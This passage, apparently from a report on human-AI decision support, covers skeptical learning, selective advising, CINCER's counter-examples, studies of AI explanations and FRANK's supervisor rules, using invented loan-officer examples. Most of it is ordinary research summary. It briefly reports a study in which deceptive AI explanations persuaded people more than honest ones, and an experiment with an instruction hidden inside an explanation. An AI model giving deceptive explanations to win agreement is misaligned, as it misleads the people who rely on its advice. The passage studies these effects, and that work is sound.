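A track record also doesn't show whether the model has seen a similar case before. If the final labels upheld 90 percent of its "refuse" predictions for salaried applicants, the model applies the same 0.9 to the first self-employed one. The classifier should give unfamiliar cases a less confident score, but a random forest is poor at this. Each tree sorts cases by cut-offs such as "income above 30,000", and even a case far outside the training data falls on one side of every cut-off, so the trees may all vote the same way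 on it.

In *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes*, Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2020) identify two results of this overconfidence: the model never learns new kinds of cases because it doesn't ask about them, and it keeps challenging the user regardless of how reliable the user has been. They replaced the forest with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that returns a range of plausible scores instead of a single one. The centre of the range is the mean, μ, and its width is the standard deviation, σ, which is small close to known examples and grows as cases become less familiar.

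The system has one Gaussian process for each label, and all of them share the same σ. It predicts the label with the highest mean and then makes two random choices, with these probabilities:

chance of asking for a label = 1 − Φ(μ(model's label) / σ)

chance of challenging = Φ((μ(model's label) − μ(user's label)) / σ)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. The system uses the second formula only if it has asked for a label and the user's answer differs from the prediction. In the two invented applications below, the model predicts "refuse" and the officer would say "approve".

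| | Familiar applicant | Unfamiliar applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for "refuse" | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Mean for "approve" | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| σ | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Chance of asking for a label | 0.3% | 46% |
| Chance of challenging the answer | 98% | 52% |

The formula for asking works as intended, since the system rarely asks about the familiar applicant and often asks about the unfamiliar one. The formula for challenging is awkward because it makes the model challenge the user at least half the time when they disagree over labels it already knows, even when it has almost no information. The model always predicts the label with the highest mean, so the difference between the means can't be negative, and Φ of zero or more is at least 0.5. This minimum doesn't apply to a label the user has just introduced, because the model has no mean for it yet.

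A phone app limits the number of challenges by asking for few labels. A loan officer labels every file, so half or more of all disagreements would lead to a challenge, which is harmful if the officer is more accurate than the model. A simple fix is to double the probability and subtract 1, which would leave the familiar applicant at about 95 percent and lower the unfamiliar one to 4 percent.

The formula also slightly overstates the model's confidence, given the assumptions behind it. The researchers treat the Gaussian processes as independent, so the variances of the two scores should add up and σ should be multiplied by √2. The chance of a challenge for the familiar applicant would then be 92 percent instead of 98, and the minimum would still be one half.

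### Tests at 10 and 40 percent noise

Bontempelli and colleagues first tested the redesign on artificial data, using points on a plane grouped into six clusters, one for each label. A simulated user gave a wrong label 10 percent of the time in one set of tests and 40 percent in the other. The user never changed a correct label when challenged. When challenged on a wrong label, it could answer wrongly again, at the same rate, unlike the simulated students in the phone evaluation. The points arrived either in random order or one cluster at a time, which imitated a user who keeps encountering new places and activities.

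The researchers adjusted the random-forest version first to match the new method's F1 score and then to match its number of queries. The forest outperformed the new method, by about 5 percent, only when the data had 10 percent noise and arrived in random order and the forest could make as many queries as it needed. In the other conditions, it either queried the label of nearly every point or stopped querying too early. It did worst when its queries were limited and the clusters arrived in sequence, because its confidence rose after it had received mostly one label.

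With 10 percent noise, the Gaussian-process version was almost as accurate as a version that challenged every label, and it was still close with 40 percent. In every test, it beat a version that never challenged labels, and it needed only 10 to 20 extra questions.

On the Trento data, the forest stopped improving after about 70 cases, while the new method kept improving until about 200 and issued only around 15 challenges. The new method's advantage over the forest is well supported, but because a program again supplied the true locations, these tests can't show how a person responds to a model that challenges half of its weakest disagreements.

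### What an interruption costs

Skeptical learning compares the reliability of two labels and puts no price on the user's attention. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, include that price. Their system first estimates how likely a particular user is to accept a contradiction. It then learns a set of if-then rules that minimises

sum over all cases of [ chance of acceptance × 1{label is wrong} + α × 1{label contradicts the user} ]

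The label here is the one the rules recommend, or the user's own if they recommend nothing. The number α is the cost of considering one contradiction, as a fraction of the cost of one wrong decision. With two labels, exactly one party to a disagreement is right, so the formula implies that a challenge is worth making when

chance of acceptance × (2 × chance that the model is right − 1) > α

Suppose the officer accepts 70 percent of challenges and the bank sets α at 0.1. If the model has an 80 percent chance of being right, the expected gain is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is well above α, so the system should challenge the label. At 55 percent the gain is only 0.07, so it should not. If α is 1, no challenge is worthwhile.

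The researchers tested the system with simulated users on several datasets, including loan applications from the credit-scoring company FICO. The table shows the share of wrong final decisions on the loan data when contradictions carry no penalty.

| Simulated user | User alone | Always advising | Selective advising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice only where the user is weak | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
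| Mostly accepts advice where the user is weak | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| Accepts advice only where the user is strong | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

Constant advice is slightly better for a user who always knows when to accept it. For the other two users, constant advice is worse than no advice, and selective advising avoids that loss. These figures assume the system knows exactly which advice the user will accept, but a real bank would have to estimate that from a limited number of past challenges.

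*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024), a later paper, describes a system that uses the user's confidence as well as the model's to predict whether the user will accept its advice. The doubt score, by contrast, leaves out the officer's certainty.

Withholding advice that the user would reject can leave the user's bias unquestioned, much as happened with officer B's stubbornness. If an officer always dismisses challenges about women's applications, the system will learn that these challenges waste time and stop making them. To catch such bias, a bank could exempt a random share of disagreements from the filter, or send the withheld challenges to the supervisor.

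*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) gives better evidence that selective advice helps real people. The study asked 1,096 online participants to estimate, for each of 50 criminal defendants, the risk that the defendant would break the terms of their release before trial. After making their own estimate, participants saw an algorithm's estimate always, never, at random, or when a learned policy predicted that it was closer to the truth than theirs, depending on their group. Another group saw it only when it actually was closer, which showed the best that timing could achieve.

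| When participants saw the advice | Advice accepted | Average score (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.560 |
| Always | 30.5% | 0.578 |
| At random times | 68.3% | 0.578 |
| When the learned policy chose | 73.5% | 0.622 |
| Only when the algorithm was closer | 72.3% | 0.653 |

The learned policy gave advice on 37 percent of the estimates. Most of the rise in acceptance seems to come from people seeing less advice, since randomly timed advice had nearly the same effect. But of the two, only the learned policy improved the average score over constant advice. An auditor should therefore not take a high acceptance rate as proof that a system challenges the right cases.

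Compared with constant advice, the policy cut false alarms about defendants who kept to their terms from 38.0 to 22.9 percent, but it raised the share of missed violations from 41.8 to 51.4 percent. A lender would need to check both kinds of error, because refusing a good applicant harms different people than approving a bad one.

Training the policy required the true outcome of each past case, which the researchers had because every defendant in their data had been released. A bank knows the outcomes only of the loans it approved, so it could learn when to question an approval much more easily than when to question a refusal.

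A designer can also reduce interruptions by grouping challenges. In their 2025 field study, Bontempelli and colleagues sent each day's challenges at 7 p.m., though on most days more than half went unanswered. At a bank, the grouped challenges would have to reach the officer before the decisions go out to applicants. An officer who sees them side by side might also notice a pattern, such as four disputed refusals that all concern women with repayments at 35 percent of income.

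## Showing the user why a label is questioned

Skeptical learning checks a label only once, when it arrives. A wrong label that passes the check stays in the training data, as does any mistake in the data the model started with. Many of these mistakes get in early, when the model has too few examples to challenge users' labels, and they make the model more likely to accept similar mistakes later.

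*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* introduced CINCER, a system that attaches a past case to each challenge. The past case shows the user why the model disagrees, and the user can correct that case if it turns out to be the real mistake. Finding such cases works well in simulations, but most experiments with real people have had discouraging results on whether explanations help them decide when to accept a challenge.

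### How CINCER works

When a labelled case arrives, CINCER goes through four steps:

1. It calculates the margin, a measure borrowed from skeptical learning, which is the model's probability for its own label minus its probability for the user's. If the margin is below a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.2, the user's label goes into the training data unchallenged.
2. Otherwise, it searches the training data for the past case that most strongly supports the model's prediction. This case is the counter-example.
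3. It shows the user both cases, and the user can relabel either one, both or neither.
4. It retrains the model on the result.

Suppose an annotator is labelling handwritten digits and marks a picture of a 7 as "1". The model gives "7" a probability of 0.85 and "1" a probability of 0.10, so the margin is 0.75 and CINCER looks for a counter-example. It finds an older picture correctly labelled "7". The annotator compares the two pictures, notices the mistake and corrects the new label.

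The annotator then correctly marks a 4 as "4", but the model gives "9" a probability of 0.60 and "4" a probability of 0.30. This time the counter-example is an earlier picture of a 4 that was mislabelled "9". The annotator keeps the new label and corrects the old one. Ordinary skeptical learning would also have challenged the new label, but it would have left the old mistake in the data, where it could have caused more false alarms.

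### Finding the counter-example

The obvious way to find the counter-example is to delete each past case in turn, retrain the model, and pick the case whose removal most raises the probability of the user's label. With 1,000 past cases, every challenge would take 1,000 retrainings.

An influence function estimates the same effect without any retraining. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss ℓ for one case is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The gradient ∇ℓ measures how that loss changes as each parameter increases. The influence of a past case *z* on the parameters is

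influence(*z*) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move. A sharp curve means that the other cases hold the parameters firmly in place, so a single case can't shift them far. That is why the formula uses the inverse of H. To find the counter-example, CINCER picks the past case with the highest score, where

score = −∇ℓ(new case) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(past case)

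The score is high when the two gradients point in opposite directions, which means fitting the past case makes the model fit the user's new label less well.

Suppose that a model has a single parameter, H is 0.1, and there are 100 past cases. The officer approves an applicant for whom the model gives "approve" a 20 percent probability, and the gradient for this label is −0.8.

| Past case | Gradient | Score | Probability of "approve" for the new applicant if this case is removed |
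|---|---|---|---|
| First refusal | 0.20 | 1.6 | 20.32% |
| Second refusal | 0.05 | 0.4 | 20.08% |
| An approval | −0.60 | −4.8 | 19.04% |

The first refusal has the highest score, so it becomes the counter-example. A large gradient usually means the model fits a case poorly, and a wrong label is a common reason for a poor fit. The search therefore tends to find old labelling mistakes.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the curvature is positive. Neural networks usually stop short of one, and wrong labels distort the curve further. If H came out as −0.1 in the example, every score would change sign and the ranking would reverse, so the first refusal would come last instead of first. The researchers found the rankings unstable in practice, so they replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix:

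F = average over past cases of E[ ∇log P(*y*) · ∇log P(*y*)ᵀ ]

P(*y*) is the model's probability for label *y*, and E is the average over the possible labels, weighted by those probabilities. With one parameter, F is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. F also keeps much of the Hessian's information about curvature. For a network with a million parameters, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, so CINCER calculates it only for the network's last layer.

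### Three requirements for a counter-example

The researchers wanted a counter-example to be contrastive, influential and pertinent. A contrastive counter-example explains the challenge, because without it the model would assign the user's label a higher probability. If an influential counter-example is mislabelled, correcting it would improve the model as much as possible. A pertinent counter-example is one the user can recognise as relevant.

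The score covers both of the first two requirements. For a model trained with this loss, the gradient of a label's probability equals the gradient of its loss times a negative number that is the same for every past case. Ranking past cases by how contrastive they are therefore gives the same order as ranking them by influence.

CINCER considers only past cases whose recorded label matches the model's prediction, so that the counter-example is pertinent. At least one of the two labels, old or new, is then probably wrong. The past case may still look nothing like the new one, since outliers often have a large influence. If that confuses users, the researchers suggest limiting the search to similar cases.

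At a bank, the matching rule could hide bias. In the earlier loan example, the model had learned the officer's stricter limit for women and challenged the approval of a seventh applicant, a woman with repayments at 35 percent of income. The counter-example would probably be applicant D, another woman at 35 percent, whom the officer had refused. The officer would see two inconsistent decisions about women and could make them consistent by refusing the new applicant. Comparing her with applicant C, a man with the same finances who got a loan, would be more revealing, but CINCER would never show C because his label is "approve".

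Loan files are also harder to recheck than digits. An annotator can see that an old picture shows a 4, but the officer can't tell from D's file whether she would have repaid. If the officer corrects her label, the training data improve, but D still has no loan unless the bank reopens her application.

### What the CINCER experiments found

The researchers tested CINCER on five public datasets: personal records for predicting income, measurements of breast tumours, newsgroup posts, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They changed 20 percent of the training labels at random. Each model started with 100 or 500 examples, 20 percent of them mislabelled. A program stood in for the annotator and answered with the original labels.

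CINCER corrected between 33 and 80 percent more labels than versions that never asked the annotator to relabel an old case. It found about 75 percent of the wrong labels, while the other methods found about 50 percent, and only about 5 percent of its queries involved two correct labels. About a third of the corrections were to old cases. Its F1 scores were also higher, but the paper plots them without stating the size of the gain.

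All methods made a similar number of queries, about 37 for the digits and 58 for the newsgroup posts. But the annotator checks two labels in a CINCER query and only one in a query without a counter-example, so part of the advantage comes from extra checking. A fairer comparison is with a version that shows the most similar past case instead of the most influential one, since the annotator also checks two labels there. CINCER still had better F1 scores, even on the income data, where both versions corrected the same number of labels.

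Systematic bias would be a harder test than random errors. If the officer has refused dozens of women at 35 percent, correcting one refusal leaves the others in place to support the next challenge. The researchers suggest that later versions could correct groups of related labels together.

These experiments show that CINCER finds the right cases to recheck. They don't test whether a counter-example helps someone judge a challenge, because the program gave the correct label whatever CINCER displayed.

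### Other ways to explain a challenge

FRANK, the system in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*, explains a prediction only if the user asks. Its model is a decision tree, so it can show the rule behind the prediction, such as "if the candidate has more than five years' experience and a good attitude, hire". It can also show similar cases, real or invented. In FRANK, an "example" is a case that the model labels with the label it suggested, and a "counter-example" is one that it labels with the user's label. CINCER, by contrast, uses "counter-example" for a case that supports the model.

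Other systems use feature weights, which show how much each fact counted towards the prediction, or counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the model to predict something else. For the seventh applicant, the officer might see the following.

| Explanation | What the officer might see |
|---|---|
| Decision rule | "If repayments are above 30% of income and the applicant is a woman, refuse" |
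| Similar case with the model's label | D, a woman at 35%, refused |
| Similar case with the officer's label | C, a man at 35%, approved |
| Feature weights | Sex counts twice as much towards "refuse" as repayments do |
| Counterfactual | "The prediction would be 'approve' if repayments were 25%" |
| Known weak spots | "The model is often wrong about self-employed applicants" |

The rule, the feature weights and applicant C all show the bias the model has learned, but applicant D and this counterfactual don't, although they describe the same model accurately. If the bank had left sex out of the model's inputs, the rule might use part-time work instead, and the officer would have to recognise it as a proxy for sex.

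The officer can learn about the model's known weak spots before starting work, because they explain its record rather than a single prediction. Barot (2024), in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, describes a 2022 experiment in which Mozannar and colleagues trained people this way for a question-answering task. The training included cases where the model was confident and right, confident and wrong, or unsure. Afterwards, people were better at deciding when to leave the answer to the model.

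An explanation can also be wrong when the prediction is right. Barot cites a 2024 study of a model that often diagnosed medical cases correctly but misread the images and gave faulty reasons. A doctor who noticed the bad reasoning might reject a correct diagnosis.

### Whether explanations improve the decision

A good explanation should make people accept more correct challenges and fewer incorrect ones. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) used loan applications to compare four kinds of explanation: similar cases, feature weights, decision rules and counterfactuals. Their 288 participants had little experience of lending, and each judged eight applications after a practice round.

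None of the explanations improved accuracy by the strict standard the researchers had set in advance, though counterfactuals and feature weights came close. Displaying high model confidence had a much clearer effect, more than tripling the odds that people agreed with a prediction. But the researchers had chosen cases in which only two of the four high-confidence predictions were correct, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones.

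*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that most closely matches a challenge. Its 283 participants first predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw the system's suggestion and made a final choice. The system was right on 11 of the 15 cases. When the system disagreed with them, participants switched 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent if it was wrong.

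Feature weights written out as text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5, although the estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 2 to 22. The effect was much weaker among people with experience of AI. Among people without that experience, the text was almost equally persuasive whether the system was right or wrong.

In the earlier bank example, the model was right 80 percent of the time, and the officer's accuracy was either 75 or 90 percent. The table applies these acceptance rates to both officers.

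| Participants | Correct challenges accepted | Incorrect challenges accepted | Final accuracy, 75% officer | Final accuracy, 90% officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with or without an explanation | 48% | 34% | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| No AI experience, text explanation | 76.7% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| AI experience, text explanation | 51.1% | 36.9% | 79.7% | 87.4% |

Persuasive text barely changes the weaker officer's accuracy, because the extra good corrections and the extra bad ones nearly cancel out. It lowers the stronger officer's accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The figures for each group are only descriptive, and a professional may respond differently.

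Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction inside one of the explanations, and 87 percent of those tested missed it. The system agreed with everyone's first choice on that case, which makes the result less worrying. People spent about twice as long on the second decision when the system disagreed with them, so they may read a challenge more carefully. Those who took longer over their first choice were less likely to change it.

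Other recent experiments found that explanations mainly increase agreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People rejected 40.0 percent of the wrong advice without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 points, but only because most of the advice was correct. A model's challenges may be correct less often than this advice was. In the bank example, if the model challenges every disagreement, 57 percent of its challenges to the weaker officer are correct, compared with 31 percent of those to the stronger one.

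The same experiment gives a reason to be careful about showing several pieces of supporting evidence. Some participants saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details, as well as the overall advice. This made them accept more of the correct advice, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. The effect appeared when the two verdicts agreed, although agreement didn't make the advice any more likely to be right. Three similar loan files with the same label could affect an officer in the same way, especially if all three contain the same mistake.

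Earlier studies had similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions didn't improve it further. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated statements as true or false and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI system's verdict. False verdicts persuaded more people when they came with an explanation, and these deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. People found the deceptive explanations less credible when the reasons didn't logically support the verdict.

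The evidence on showing similar cases, which matters most for CINCER, is mixed. Cau and Spano describe one 2023 study in which examples improved accuracy when the AI was right, and another in which people followed a confident but mistaken AI more often when shown examples than when shown feature weights or rules.

### Evidence that the user can check

Explanations seem to work better when they give people something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested 308 people on factual questions that most people get wrong. Participants saw a chatbot's answer with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

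| What came with the answer | Agreement with correct answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Only the links improved both figures, and adding an explanation to them undid most of their benefit on wrong answers. When an explanation visibly contradicted itself, 69.7 percent of people accepted the wrong answer, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent. A system that hides contradictions in its explanations would therefore remove a useful warning.

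*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern with citations that link a chatbot's claims to the underlying analysis. With these citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also reports over-reliance in other cases, particularly when clinicians found an explanation very reassuring. People's existing attitudes to AI may matter as much as the explanation. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reports that these attitudes influenced whether clinicians accepted AI recommendations in 10 of 11 studies.

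For a loan officer, checkable evidence could be the policy clause that applies, the payslip behind an income figure, or the full file of a similar applicant. The challenge itself should include this evidence, because people often don't follow links. In the chatbot experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't open them. However, the people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with.

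## Writing the supervisor's rules and ordering the checks

Challenges and explanations leave the final label with the user, so a loan officer who finds a policy too strict could read the explanation, disagree and approve the loan anyway. A credit manager who must make sure that nobody with an open bankruptcy gets a loan needs decisions to follow the company's rules or the law, whatever the officer believes. FRANK, the system by Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia, lets a supervisor such as this manager write those rules and applies them before three other checks.

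### Own views and imposed standards

Whether a supervisor should impose a standard depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, in which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply one standard set out in written guidelines. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive labels, because an imposed standard would erase those differences. A social media company needs prescriptive labels to train a model that enforces its content policy.

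A bank needs both policy and its officers' judgment. If policy has settled how to treat a bankruptcy, the bank doesn't need an officer's personal opinion on it, but it does pay the officer to judge whether a new business is likely to survive. Officers should know which questions policy has settled and which are left to them.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much guidance annotators need to apply a shared standard instead of their personal views. They split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and asked everyone to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

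| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 73.9 percent, but a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67 percent. The short definition made no useful difference. A credit manager who tells officers to "lend prudently" should therefore expect them to keep following their own views.

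High agreement doesn't prove that people applied the guidelines correctly. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators labelled 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety, and two reviewers then checked every post against the guidelines. The reviewers changed 120 of the 511 labels the annotators had agreed on. In 80 of the 489 disagreements, they chose a label that neither annotator had given. Some of these changes may reflect the reviewers' own habits, since one reviewer proposed each label and the other only checked it.

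Skeptical learning would miss all 120 of those labels because it does nothing when both parties agree. A supervisor's rule should therefore apply even when the officer and the model give the same label.

### FRANK's four checks

Once the user has labelled a case and the model has made its own prediction, FRANK applies its checks in this order:

1. **Supervisor's rule.** If a rule covers the case, the label must match the rule.
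2. **Similar past case.** The system looks for a similar case that the user labelled differently.
3. **Doubt-based challenge.** If the model's doubt score is above the threshold, it asks the user to reconsider.
4. **Group check.** From time to time, the system compares the decisions that different groups have received.

The user must follow the supervisor's rule but may refuse the model's challenge. The past-case and group checks test the user's decisions for inconsistency and bias. An officer can have a good reason to treat two similar applicants differently, such as a forged payslip in one file. A bank should then let the officer keep both labels and ask for the reason in writing.

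The rule comes first to save time, since the officer might otherwise spend ten minutes on a dispute with the model and then have the rule replace the result. The past-case check can be useful as soon as there is one similar case, whereas the model needs many examples before its challenges are useful. The group check comes last because it needs a batch of decisions.

This order causes a problem when policy changes. Suppose the bank introduces the bankruptcy rule in March. An approval from February may then contradict a refusal that the rule requires, and the past-case check would flag an inconsistency that isn't the officer's fault. The bank should exclude or relabel old cases that a new rule would have decided differently.

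### Two applications

Two more people apply to the bank that handled applicants A to F. G is a man whose repayments would take 25 percent of his income, but he has an open bankruptcy. H is a woman whose repayments would take 35 percent of her income, and she has no bankruptcy. The officer still has a stricter limit for women, and the model has learned it.

| Step | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's first label | Approve | Refuse |
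| Supervisor's rule: refuse if there is an open bankruptcy | Label becomes "refuse" | Does not apply |
| Similar past case | Cannot change the label | C, a man at 35%, got a loan, so the officer switches to "approve" |
| Doubt-based challenge | Cannot change the label | Model predicts "refuse", and the officer keeps "approve" |
| Final label | Refuse | Approve |

In H's case, the model scores "refuse" at 0.7 and "approve" at 0.3. If its track record for "refuse" is 0.8 and the officer's for "approve" is 0.9, the doubt score is 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29. This is above a threshold of 0.05, so the model challenges the officer just after the officer has corrected a biased decision. H gets her loan only because the officer is allowed to refuse the challenge.

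The past-case check helps H only if it ignores sex when it searches for similar applicants. If it counts sex as a relevant difference, it finds D instead of C and reports nothing wrong.

With G and H included, the bank has approved two of four men and two of four women. A group check that compares approval rates would find no difference, although D still has no loan. G's bankruptcy lowered the men's approval rate and so hid the officer's earlier mistake.

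### Conditions for a safe rule

Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia say the supervisor's rules should be narrow and mutually exclusive, and should not use sensitive attributes.

Mutually exclusive rules never cover the same case. "Refuse if there is an open bankruptcy" and "approve if repayments are below 20 percent of income" are not mutually exclusive, because an applicant with an open bankruptcy and repayments at 15 percent of income meets both conditions. Adding "and there is no open bankruptcy" to the approval rule removes the overlap.

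The ban on sensitive attributes blocks a rule such as "refuse women above 30 percent" but not one that uses a proxy, such as "refuse part-time workers". The group check can reveal the effect on women only if it includes cases decided by a rule. Its warning should then go to the supervisor, because the officer cannot change those decisions.

Narrowness limits the damage from a bad rule. If everyone follows the rule, its direct effect is

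change in accuracy = share of cases covered × (rule's accuracy on them − user's accuracy on them)

The table applies this formula to two invented rules and an officer who is right on 75 percent of the cases each rule covers.

| Rule | Cases covered | Rule's accuracy on them | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if there is an open bankruptcy | 5% | 95% | +1 point |
| Refuse if there has ever been a missed payment | 60% | 50% | −15 points |

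A narrow rule can't improve overall accuracy by much either. Its main purpose is to guarantee the right treatment of a few cases where the bank has no discretion.

### Wording and testing a rule

Vague terms can also make a rule stricter than the supervisor intended. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented simple codes for clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. Some participants only reported whether features such as high sugar in a meal were present, and the researchers then applied the code mechanically. Others read the code and judged whether the meal, outfit, dog or comment broke it.

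Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled every item in each condition. Applying the codes mechanically produced more violations under all four. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Telling people what the features would help to assess didn't remove the difference.

Suppose a bank's rule is "refuse if employment is unstable". If a clerk ticks a box for unstable employment and the software then refuses the loan, the bank will probably turn away people whom the clerk would have accepted if asked to apply the policy directly. "Less than six months in the present job" leaves less room for interpretation. If the policy depends on judgement, the clerk should decide whether it calls for refusal, and the software should not refuse automatically.

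Trying a rule on a few cases before it takes effect can expose gaps in its wording. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers used about 50 pilot samples to find ambiguous or missing rules, and revised the guidelines before the real labelling began. A pilot doesn't guarantee a good rule, though. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) notes that there is no standard quality check for guidelines themselves, and leaves the automatic detection of overly broad rules to future work.

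A bank can partly test a proposed rule by applying it to its old files. Suppose the missed-payment rule would have reversed 300 past approvals, and 270 of those borrowers repaid. The rule would have prevented 30 bad loans and 270 good ones. A rule that forces approvals is harder to test, because the bank has no repayment records for the applicants it refused.

### What the simulations found

Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia tested FRANK on 2,000 records from each of three datasets. One was Adult, which contains US census records and is commonly used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Another was COMPAS, which contains records of US defendants and is commonly used to study predictions of reoffending.

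Five simulated users, who differed in expertise and in how readily they accepted FRANK's suggestions, supplied the labels. The perfect user always gave the correct label, and the Bayesian user chose labels by estimating probabilities. The researchers concluded that FRANK's interventions improved the accuracy and fairness of the decisions.

However, the supervisor's rule could also make labels much less accurate. On COMPAS, a rule based on whether the defendant had any prior offence cut the accuracy of the final labels from 1.00 to 0.65, even though the perfect user proposed the right label every time. The rule was too broad, because many people with a prior offence don't reoffend, and the user had to follow it even when certain that it was wrong.

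A bad rule can also affect cases that it doesn't cover. The model retrains on the final labels, including those set by the rule, and may predict similar labels elsewhere. The rule can also lower the user's track record. If an officer approves 70 applications and a rule reverses 20 of them, the officer's record for "approve" falls to 50/70, or 0.71, even if all 70 approvals were right. The doubt score then rises, and the model challenges more of the officer's later approvals. Leaving rule-decided cases out of the track records would prevent this second effect.

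FRANK did not outperform plain skeptical learning in every comparison, and the COMPAS rule shows one way it can do worse. Plain skeptical learning has no compulsory rules, so a perfect user who refuses every incorrect challenge keeps an accuracy of 1.00. A rule can do less harm to a weak user's accuracy, and may improve it if the rule is right more often than the user on the cases it covers. So the benefit of FRANK's first check depends on the supervisor as much as on the software.

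On the Adult dataset, adding explanations to FRANK's suggestions raised the Bayesian user's acceptance of them from 52 to 94 percent, but accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.77. Since Adult has only two labels, the fall suggests that the extra acceptances introduced more errors than they corrected.

This matches the experiments with real people, but the 94 percent figure doesn't measure how persuasive a loan officer would find the explanations, because the researchers programmed the user's response to them.

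### Compulsory rules and refusable ones

Hospitals have long faced a similar choice, because prescribing software can either warn a doctor or block the order. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts. A supervisor could reasonably conclude from this that an important rule must be compulsory.

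But many of those overrides are sensible. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions from the 62 primary-care providers who overrode them most often. The researchers judged 338 of the overrides, or 68.2 percent, to be appropriate. Compulsory alerts would have stopped the other 158 prescriptions but also blocked those 338. That would be worthwhile only if, on average, an inappropriate prescription did more than about twice as much harm as blocking an appropriate one. The systematic review also reports that one alert was nearly impossible to override and caused clinically important delays in treatment.

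A middle course is to let the rule set a default that people can change. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania does this when it decides which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a model gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or higher and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software defaults to an investigation. Reports with scores up to 12 default to no investigation if all the children are at least seven. Supervisors may override either default.

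Supervisors often override the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County cites a 2018 study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the investigations that the tool marked as mandatory. The county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the default in 61 percent of the reports flagged for investigation between December 2016 and November 2018.

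This discretion proved useful during the tool's first year, when a software fault caused it to display some incorrect risk scores. Staff decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones, presumably because staff also had other information about the families. If staff had been required to follow the displayed scores, they would have had to act on the incorrect ones.

People who have the right to refuse may not feel free to use it. According to the county's summary of interviews, some call screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback. A default will be close to compulsory in practice if an officer can accept it with one click but has to fill in a two-page form to depart from it.

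Discretion may also introduce bias. A participant in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) did not want a tool to make the whole decision, but wondered whether letting caseworkers override it was itself a form of bias. The same concern applies to a loan officer who makes exceptions mostly for men. A bank that allows exceptions should record who made each one, for whom and why, and include the exceptions in the group check.

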